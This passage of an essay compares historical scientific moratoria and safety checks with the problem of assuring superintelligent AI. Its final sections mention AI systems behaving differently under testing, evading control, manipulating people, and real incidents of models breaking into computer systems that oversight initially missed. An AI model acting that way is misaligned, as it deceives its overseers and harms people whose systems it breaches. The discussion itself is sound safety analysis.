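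In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued binding guidelines modeled on the Asilomar rules. The guidelines banned some experiments outright but applied only to scientists with federal funding. Competition soon strained them. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the copies and repeated the work with an approved one. The breach became public only months later. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its human insulin experiments to a British military laboratory with the strictest containment. Genentech, a new private company, was the first to produce human insulin, using a gene it had built chemically, which the rules on human DNA did not cover.

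NIH began relaxing the guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory precautions. By then scientists had some evidence that the work was safe. Mice exposed to *E. coli* carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, for example, hardly ever caught the virus. No epidemic has been traced to recombinant DNA. The experts had guessed right, but most of the evidence came years after they had resumed work. If the danger had been real, scientists following the same procedure might have discovered it through an accident.

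### Who should decide?

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. Nearly everyone who voted at Asilomar was a molecular biologist, as other critics noted, so the people judging when the work was safe enough also wanted to do it. These critics also noted that the organisers had left germ warfare and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda.

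Berg and other defenders replied that a meeting of a few days could not have settled those larger questions, and that scientists had raised the alarm before any politician knew there was anything to worry about. Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, give them some support. In July 1976 the city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a board of citizens from outside the field to review it. After hearing both sides over several months, the board reached a view close to the scientists' and recommended letting the work resume under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none.

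A broader meeting might have kept the moratorium going longer, but it could hardly have started one as quickly. Scientists can stop their work within weeks because they don't need a law to do it, and they can start again just as easily.

### More transmissible viruses

*Gain-of-function* research gives a microbe new abilities. The disputed kind makes a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, often to learn which natural mutations to watch for. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each produced a version of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it.

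In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause, which they extended to a year. Only a few laboratories could do such experiments, and their leaders had signed, so anyone who broke the pause would have been noticed and would have gained little beyond publishing earlier. The pause held, but the modified viruses already existed when it began, and both teams published their methods in 2012. The researchers resumed the work in countries that had settled on safety rules, without having resolved how dangerous it was.

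The US government imposed the next halt. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, it stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH halted 21 projects but later exempted ten. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

This halt did not cover foreign or privately funded laboratories, and officials found it hard to say which experiments it did cover. In 2016 NIH decided that it did not apply to experiments with hybrid bat coronaviruses that NIH was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through an American organisation, EcoHealth Alliance. NIH told Congress in 2021 that EcoHealth had not promptly reported that one hybrid made mice sicker than the original virus did. (The viruses in those experiments were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have been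 its source.) A funder that relies on researchers to report their own surprising results may learn of a breach years after it happens.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight. He ordered a pause on such research at home until officials wrote a new policy. They missed his 120-day deadline. The order also called for a plan to deal with research that uses no federal money.

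More study may not end this dispute. Founding members of the US government's biosecurity advisory board recall in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026) that well-informed people on both sides often could not agree, because weighing risks against benefits is partly a question of values. They propose asking, before any dangerous experiment, whether it addresses a problem people need to solve to protect humanity from a significant threat.

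### Heritable gene editing

A heritable edit changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, so the resulting child can pass the change on. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made such edits cheap. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said in a non-binding statement that it would be irresponsible to use heritable edits to make babies before there was good evidence of safety and broad agreement in society.

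He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. He expected scientific fame and hoped to bring prestige to China. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised against them, but none had made the plans public. The news broke when a journalist found the experiment in a Chinese register of clinical trials. A third edited child was born in 2019, and that December a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally.

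The punishment probably deterred others, and China has since made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. No other births from edited embryos are publicly known. But He Jiankui revealed his work because he wanted recognition. A private clinic selling edits to discreet parents would have reason to keep quiet, and the children might look like anyone else.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium on heritable editing, suggesting about five years. Governments never agreed on one, though dozens of countries prohibit the practice under their own laws. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the country's drug regulator from considering applications for trials of heritable editing. Even so, Preventive, a San Francisco company, had raised about $30 million by 2025 to study whether heritable editing can be made safe, and at least two other American start-ups have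 shown interest in the field. In May 2025, three professional and industry groups for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

The gene-editing norm has had to restrain far more people than the flu pause did, since thousands of fertility clinics and laboratories have some of the necessary skills. Having only one known violator is a fairly good record for gene editing, where a breach harms a few children and the norm survives. The same record would be a failure for superintelligence if the first system built escaped human control.

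### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would have the mirror-image form of every molecule. Chemists can already make long strands of mirror DNA and some large mirror proteins, but nobody has assembled even an ordinary bacterium from non-living parts. Most estimates put mirror bacteria 10 to 30 years away.

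Several researchers used to want to create mirror life. The US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a team that hoped to do so, and Chinese and European funders supported related work (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told The New York Times (2024) that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool". But in December 2024 she was the first author of a paper in *Science* in which she and 37 colleagues, among them two Nobel laureates, argued that nobody should create mirror life.

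Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which mirror proteins resisted being cut up for display to immune cells and did not reliably provoke antibodies. Bacteria constantly slip through the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body normally kills them, but mirror bacteria might survive and multiply. The viruses that prey on ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and mirror bacteria could live on nutrients that have no handedness, as *E. coli* can. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

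At Asilomar in 1975, scientists relied on containment to guard against a possible danger. Adamala and colleagues think containment would not be enough for mirror bacteria. A designer could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but evolution or human error might undo this safeguard, and anyone who obtained the bacteria could remove it fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some places but not the whole living world. Adamala and colleagues therefore oppose building mirror organisms unless "compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build them, much as Bess would for superintelligence.

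It is hard to see how anyone could fully meet that burden. Experts at a British government meeting in January 2025 noted that people would not understand many of the risks unless mirror life existed. Researchers can still test parts of the argument safely, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but Ireland reports that the evidence on immune evasion is less certain. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, says in BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026) that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He expects mirror organisms to be a much smaller threat than drug-resistant germs.

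The warning nevertheless quickly affected the people best able to create mirror bacteria. In 2025 two of its authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating them had stopped. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) lists many of the official responses.

| Date | Who | What they did |
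|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers, after a meeting at Asilomar | Signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks |
| 2025 | UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium |
| September 2025 | Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety | Endorsed the recommendations in *Science* |
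| November 2025 | Renaissance Philanthropy, an American funder | Explained why it would not pay for work towards mirror organisms |
| February 2026 | A Chinese arms control association and the American Nuclear Threat Initiative | Called jointly for international frameworks to guard against mirror life |
| March 2026 | The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Published a brief calling for "red lines" well before mirror life is feasible |

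None of these steps legally prevents anyone from building a mirror bacterium. Funders' refusals have the most practical effect, because the work would be expensive. Other funders have not gone as far, and Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. In February 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not yet declared a moratorium even on research aimed directly at mirror life. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.

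Scientists disagree most about the work that comes before a mirror bacterium. A *ribosome* is the part of a cell that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome would make it much easier to produce mirror proteins for medicine, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Fady would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept one if its makers never put it into a cell. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the *Science* warning and co-founded a mirror-protein company, wants the limit set well before the final danger, because even slightly exceeding a limit set too late could be disastrous. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, considers mirror organisms far beyond present science. According to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026), he and others think it premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research.

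Anyone who broke a moratorium on mirror bacteria would have little to gain. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules without the bacteria, and a weapon that might infect everyone would be useless to nearly any government. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) warns that some scientists might still try to make mirror bacteria because they reject the evidence of danger or believe they can control it, and that a state might wrongly think it could control such a weapon. Scientists of either kind might go ahead even if they feared no rival, and those who think the danger is exaggerated will see a moratorium as a pointless obstacle.

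Defectors might also be hard to spot. Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable warning signs before the first mirror organism exists. Participants in the British meeting heard that existing methods of disease surveillance could not detect one, because they recognise only molecules of the natural handedness. MacKenzie and colleagues propose a test using dyes that give off light with a different twist depending on the handedness of the molecules they stick to. Such a test might help contain an escape, but it would work only after someone had created the organism. To intervene earlier, Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring purchases of the mirror building blocks of DNA and stopping anyone from producing a full mirror genome.

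Kalra and colleagues want the United States to promise not to build mirror life even if it suspects that another country is doing so. The United States would lose almost nothing by making this promise, because a second mirror bacterium would not protect against the first. In the terms of the racing models, the winner's advantage is close to zero and the harm from a catastrophe is enormous, so each country does better not to build mirror life, whatever its rivals do.

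The halt on making mirror bacteria has held so far, but nobody has yet been close to making one. It will be harder to maintain if biologists learn to assemble ordinary cells from scratch and chemists build a working mirror ribosome. Each group would have good reasons for its work that have nothing to do with mirror bacteria, but together their results would leave far less work for anyone who decided to break the halt.

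## The 1940s check that a bomb would not ignite the air

The biologists who oppose making mirror bacteria want evidence of safety first. The builders of the atomic bomb once asked for something similar. In 1942, three years before they had a bomb to test, some of them feared that its heat might start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world. They calculated that it would not and continued building the bomb.

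### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to think about bomb design. One idea was to use an atomic bomb to ignite a tank of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller asked whether the bomb might ignite the air as well. Hans Bethe, who later ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what followed in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer was so alarmed that he went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe stayed behind, calculated how often nitrogen nuclei would react, and found the danger "incredibly unlikely". His calculation soon satisfied Teller, and then Oppenheimer when he returned.

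*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes Compton's recollection that it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If Compton meant it, one of the project's leaders was ready to lose the race with Germany rather than take this risk. But he never had to choose, because Bethe's answer came quickly and barely set the project back. Stopping might not have kept the world safe either, since, as Ord points out, a secret German bomb could have caused the same disaster.

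German scientists considered a related danger, a fission reaction that would not stop. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could control fission with absolute certainty. Heisenberg gave him no final answer. Hitler disliked the possibility of a runaway reaction but joked about it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* attributes Germany's loss of interest in a bomb largely to logistics, so this fear probably had little to do with it.

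### Energy gained and energy lost

Air is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei repel one another because they all carry a positive charge, but two that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. In hot enough air, that energy could drive further collisions, and the reaction would spread.

A nuclear reaction spreads through air only if the air gains energy faster than it loses energy. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which emit it as X-rays when they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes and the air cools.

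Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the two rates in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, dated 14 August 1946. Where they did not know something, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. For example, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they estimated this from the size of the nuclei, as if every pair that touched would react. They also assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), about as much as any likely reaction could. They then divided the rate of loss by the rate of gain and called the result the "safety factor". Any value above 1 means the reaction dies out.

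The factor was always above 1, but it fell as the temperature rose. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes the three physicists, who found it "disquieting" that the factor was only about 1.6 just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV. That temperature is more than 100 billion degrees, whereas Bethe (1946), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the air or water around a bomb at roughly one million degrees. Even at 20 million degrees, he wrote, the most likely reactions would release energy at least 10²⁶ times too slowly to replace the energy lost to radiation.

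A bomb would also have to heat a lot of air at once, because fast particles carry energy out of a small hot region before they can start new reactions. LA-602 put the minimum at a ball of air 57 metres in radius. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take all the energy from fissioning about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, and the physicists thought that at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would heat the air in this way. The first bomb fissioned about one kilogram of plutonium, so it fell short by a factor of roughly 100 million.

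### How sure they were

The three physicists concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spreading was even less likely. But they allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some more complicated way. They thought further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

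By the date of their report, the United States had already exploded five atomic bombs. For the first, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, the builders relied on Bethe's calculation and on more detailed ones that Konopinski had made at Los Alamos. Bethe told Horgan that he never thought about the question at Trinity. He was worried that the bomb would fizzle, because he had helped design the part that started the chain reaction. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's overseers, briefly thought it had when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

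Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a reason to make it look safe by comparison, but he was right that the evidence before Trinity was uneven. Wiescher describes wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame that helped physicists estimate how fast a fireball would radiate its energy away, but the physicists had no measurements of nitrogen fusion.

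Those came after an accelerator at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, started work in 1952, the year of the first American two-stage test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, report that nitrogen fused less readily than LA-602 had assumed. In 1975 the Livermore weapons laboratory repeated the calculation with modern methods, as its director, Batzel (1975), explained in a letter, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*. Its physicists simulated a 375-megaton explosion, assuming that nitrogen was five times as reactive as the size of its nuclei would suggest. The reactions in the air stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy. Batzel called ignition "completely impossible". The theorists of 1942 had been right, but as with recombinant DNA, much of the best evidence came after the work had gone ahead.

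### Three in a million

Popular accounts often say that the bomb's builders put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 *American Weekly* article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Compton. Later writers disagree about what it meant. *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, describes it as the limit Compton set, above which the project should not proceed. Horgan describes it as the calculated risk and puts it at slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller.

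H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist, revived the story in the *Bulletin* in 1975. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. He later told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. LA-602 gives only the ratio of losses to gains, not a probability, and it is hard to see how anyone could have turned that ratio into odds. The figure is therefore poor evidence of what the builders believed, and even weaker evidence of how much risk they would have accepted.

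Bethe's own statements also became more certain over time. Soon after the war, Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". By 1991 he was calling the idea "absolute nonsense". Later evidence justified some of this change, but the change makes his memory of being completely certain in 1945 a little less reliable.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons but got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the predicted range as 4 to 8 megatons, so the actual yield was almost double the upper limit.

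The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They treated lithium-7 as inert, but fast neutrons split it too, which also makes tritium. Ord writes that the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours and forced emergency evacuations. It also hit a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency describes the test as the only American nuclear test that caused prompt harm to civilians.

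Ord uses Castle Bravo to question the 1942 check. He argues that people should have demanded less than a 1 per cent chance of a major error in that calculation, yet American atomic scientists later made such an error with Castle Bravo, after more work and with better knowledge. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the designers of Castle Bravo overlooked a reaction, and LA-602 could have been wrong for the same reason.

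The designers of Castle Bravo, however, wanted an accurate yield, so leaving out one reaction was enough to make their answer wrong. The physicists who studied the atmosphere needed only an upper limit, so they had deliberately made their estimates too high. An error as large as Castle Bravo's would have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6, but it would have made little difference to a 100-million-fold shortfall in the energy needed to reach that temperature.

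### When the safety argument may be wrong

A calculation gives the risk of disaster only if the calculation itself is sound. Ord and colleagues show how to allow for the chance that it is not. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion, that there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and that if so, the chance of disaster is one in 100. Then

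P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the risk in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. The table varies the numbers. Its top row is the example that Ord and colleagues use.

| Claimed risk | Chance of a flaw | Chance of disaster if flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
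| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10 |

Making the claimed risk a thousand times smaller barely lowers the overall risk, because the argument is no more likely to be right. The last row shows that allowing for a mistake in the argument hardly matters when the claimed risk is already large.

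One in 1,000 is a fair or lenient estimate of how often scientific arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical journal papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. A 1999 analysis of a particle collider on Long Island, New York, took about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of it destroying the Earth was below two in a billion. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong.

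The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the case for that collider after it had been running for five years. The case relied partly on natural collisions not having destroyed the Earth. But if they had, nobody would be alive to notice, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at under one in a trillion a year.

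The hardest number to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. For Trinity, one in 100 is probably too high, since most mistakes would still have left an enormous safety margin. Critics also object that the method could be used to forbid anything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. The bomb was different because Teller had described a specific way it might ignite the air.

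### A decision made in secret

A second argument that could not share the flaws of the first would greatly reduce the risk. If each of two independent arguments has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other numbers in the worked example unchanged, the overall risk falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 90 million.

Wartime secrecy made independent checks hard to get, and no outsider reviewed the calculations before Trinity. Ord notes that the people who made them wanted their country to have the bomb, which could have made them too easily satisfied. He suggests that the project should have had one team look for the best arguments against going ahead and another redo the physics from scratch. He also doubts that one country, let alone a few of its scientists, had the right to decide for everyone else that the checking was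 good enough.

Bethe published his conclusions in March 1946, but LA-602 stayed classified until 1973. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the physicists who measured nitrogen fusion at Oak Ridge were not told directly why anyone wanted the data. In early 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics who worked in another field, wrote to Bethe about a planned underwater test. He doubted that anyone could imagine everything that might happen so far beyond past experience, and thought the case for taking even a slight risk looked very weak to an outsider. By then the bomb's builders had already taken that risk once, without the knowledge of the people exposed to it.

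The bomb's builders asked for a guarantee, which is evidence that people in a race will sometimes do so. But they also set the standard, did the calculations and judged the result, and meeting the standard did not delay them. A frontier AI company that keeps its safety evidence private could do the same.

### What AI developers lack

The bomb's builders could calculate an upper limit on the danger because they knew what air is made of and had a well-tested theory of how nuclei collide. Bethe pointed out that the collisions around a bomb would be less energetic than those physicists normally studied in the laboratory, so the theory did not have to be extended beyond what had been tested. Stars provided a separate check, because they contain the same elements as air and water, at higher temperatures than a bomb would produce around it, and take millions or billions of years to burn them.

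AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting from a system's training which aims it will keep once it is far more capable than they are. They also cannot observe an existing superintelligence as Bethe could observe the stars. The physicists got an upper bound by treating every nitrogen collision as a reaction. It is unclear what the equivalent worst-case assumption would be for a superintelligent machine, because nobody knows how to set a bound on what it might think of. An AI system might also behave differently when it is being tested, a problem the physicists did not have with nitrogen.

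Researchers who want AI companies to calculate a risk like the one attributed to Compton therefore have to accept rougher numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using them. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to go on when they warned of danger before its fatal launch in 1986. Expert judgement is often all that anyone has, and people who go ahead without an estimate are still choosing to take the risk.

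According to the same paper, the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". AI therefore belongs in the last row of the table, where a possible flaw in the argument matters least. If developers ever argue that the risk is tiny, the upper rows will apply. Bess's gambler might stake a family's lives at odds of one in a trillion, but a single argument with a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong could not provide those odds unless disaster remained almost as unlikely when the argument failed.

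## Can stability and obedience be guaranteed in advance?

Without a theory like the one that reassured the bomb's builders, the makers of a superintelligent machine would have to find assurance elsewhere. The strongest kind is a mathematical proof that the machine meets a written requirement. Testing gives weaker assurance but is much easier. A *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, can combine proofs, tests and expert judgement. Some computer scientists argue that a general proof of safety is impossible.

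### The impossibility argument

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping for ever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will loop. The checker would therefore be wrong about this program.

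Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016; journal version 2021), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, extend this result to harm. Their proof has four steps.

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and, if T stops, carries out some harmful act.
3. The new program harms people if, and only if, T stops.
4. A checker that could always detect harm could therefore also tell whether T stops, which is impossible.

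*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, applies to far more than harm. For any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no method can correctly determine whether every program has it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which uses the same trick of building a program that runs T first and then, if T stops, behaves like some program known to have the property. If someone managed to define "obeys its operators" as such a property, no method could check every program for it.

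These proofs are sound, but they concern methods that have to work on every program. Turing's and Rice's results don't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is harmless, such as one that prints one word and stops. The builder of a superintelligence needs a proof for only one machine, and can choose a design that makes the proof easier.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that even tiny programs can be too hard to analyze. Among programs of a given size that eventually stop, a *busy beaver* is the one that prints the most symbols. When they wrote, the record holder with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about 40 others of the same size ever stopped. In 2024 an online collaboration resolved the remaining cases and gave a computer-checked proof that the record could not be beaten. So people can sometimes answer a question for every program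 of a given size, even when it has no general solution. This is only mildly encouraging, because a five-state machine has ten instructions, while a large AI system has billions or trillions of trained numbers.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result and propose building safety in from the start, by constructing the whole system from a finite set of operations already proved to meet a formal standard. The system would also have to stop after a finite number of steps. However, operations that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. Reading a file and sending an email are each harmless, but a machine that does one after the other can leak a secret, so the proof would have to cover combinations too. A machine guaranteed to stop could also do damage before it stops.

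### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known plan for proving AI safe. Each system would have a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* uses the world model to check that the system meets the specification. It can produce a proof or, failing that, a reliable upper limit on the probability that the system will violate the specification.

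For an AI system that runs a city's water supply, the world model would describe how pumps, pipes and tanks respond, and allow for any plausible demand. The specification might require that pressure and chlorine always stay within set limits. The verifier would check that the system's commands keep them there. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, though it need not describe everything. Where feasible, they also want it to err on the side of overestimating danger. The Los Alamos physicists took the same precaution when they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch.

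Such a guarantee seems achievable for a waterworks. But a superintelligent adviser to a government would affect the world mostly through people, so its world model would have to predict how they respond to arguments from something much cleverer than they are. Nobody knows how to write that model, or a formal definition of harm that covers everything the adviser might cause. Alfonseca and colleagues had already objected that verification suits restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and would be useless for machines meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

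Restricted machines should not be dismissed so quickly. A builder could allow a superintelligence to produce only things that people can check, such as mathematical proofs or software with proofs attached. Such a machine would be very valuable, and its owner would not have to trust it much. But it would be less useful than an unrestricted one, and this would matter most when a rival was willing to use a machine without restrictions.

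### What proof reached in 2026

AI has since greatly reduced the work needed for one of the three components. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI systems to bring *formal verification*, which means proving that software meets a specification, into ordinary use. He pointed out that it does not matter if the AI makes things up, because a proof checker, a small program that is itself formally verified, rejects any invalid proof. People can therefore rely on a proof without trusting the machine that wrote it, and this would be just as useful with a superintelligent machine.

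Within a year he looked right. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which Anthropic's AI system, Claude, proved security properties of 123 widely used software libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Experts used to spend years on such work for a single program. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the 123 libraries took a few weeks.

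The project started from *fuzz tests*, which run a program on random inputs to try to make it crash. Claude proved that the programs behind 239 of these tests would exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never have covered them all. A separate program checked every proof. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total length of the proofs at a billion lines of code.

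The guarantee, however, applies only to single-threaded programs on a simplified model of one kind of chip and of the Linux operating system, and the libraries may have other bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, explain in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They write that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove and on what assumptions. Keles is optimistic about the technology but still feels little confidence when someone claims to have formally verified a system.

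In the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, the verifier has advanced much further than the world model and the specification, which would be the hardest parts of a proof of obedience to get right. "The machine does what authorised people direct" is harder to state exactly than "the program does not crash", because it depends on what those people meant, who counts as authorised and what they would have said about a case they did not foresee.

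A trained network also differs from a software library in how people make it. Programmers write a library line by line, and each line has a purpose that a proof can refer to. Training adjusts the numbers in a network until its behaviour scores well, and nobody chooses what any particular number is for. Claude could perhaps prove that the code that runs a network never crashes, but the same code would run an obedient network and a treacherous one equally well. Researchers have proved some facts about networks themselves. For example, they have proved that small networks that help aircraft avoid collisions give the right advice across a whole range of situations, but those networks have a few hundred neurons and take only a handful of measurements as input.

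Proof may be more useful for the software around the machine. If a bank forbids its AI system from moving money without a human signature, engineers could prove that the payment software rejects every unsigned transfer, whatever the AI system attempts, but not that the AI system would never persuade a clerk to sign.

### How many tests would be enough?

Testing requires no definition of obedience that a computer can read, only people or programs that recognise disobedience when they see it. Suppose a system fails on each independent trial with probability *p*. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a perfect record, at 95 per cent confidence, set that chance to 5 per cent:

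(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The table shows how many flawless trials it takes to rule out a given failure rate, and how long those trials would take at 1,000 an hour.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time needed |
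|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | About 60 | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 125 days |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | About 340,000 years |

Testing alone therefore falls far short of establishing the one-in-a-trillion odds that Bess's gambler might accept. Establishing a failure rate of one in a million looks feasible, but a single failure during testing raises the number of trials needed from 3 million to about 4.7 million. At that rate, a system that performs a billion tasks a day would still fail 1,000 times daily.

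The testers also have to notice every failure. If they notice only a fraction *d*, the limit rises to 3/(*dn*), so testers who miss half the failures need twice as many trials. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily a failure can go unnoticed. The company searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three cases in which a model had broken into real computer systems. In August 2026, while collecting material for METR, it found a fourth case, from January, in records that the first search had missed.

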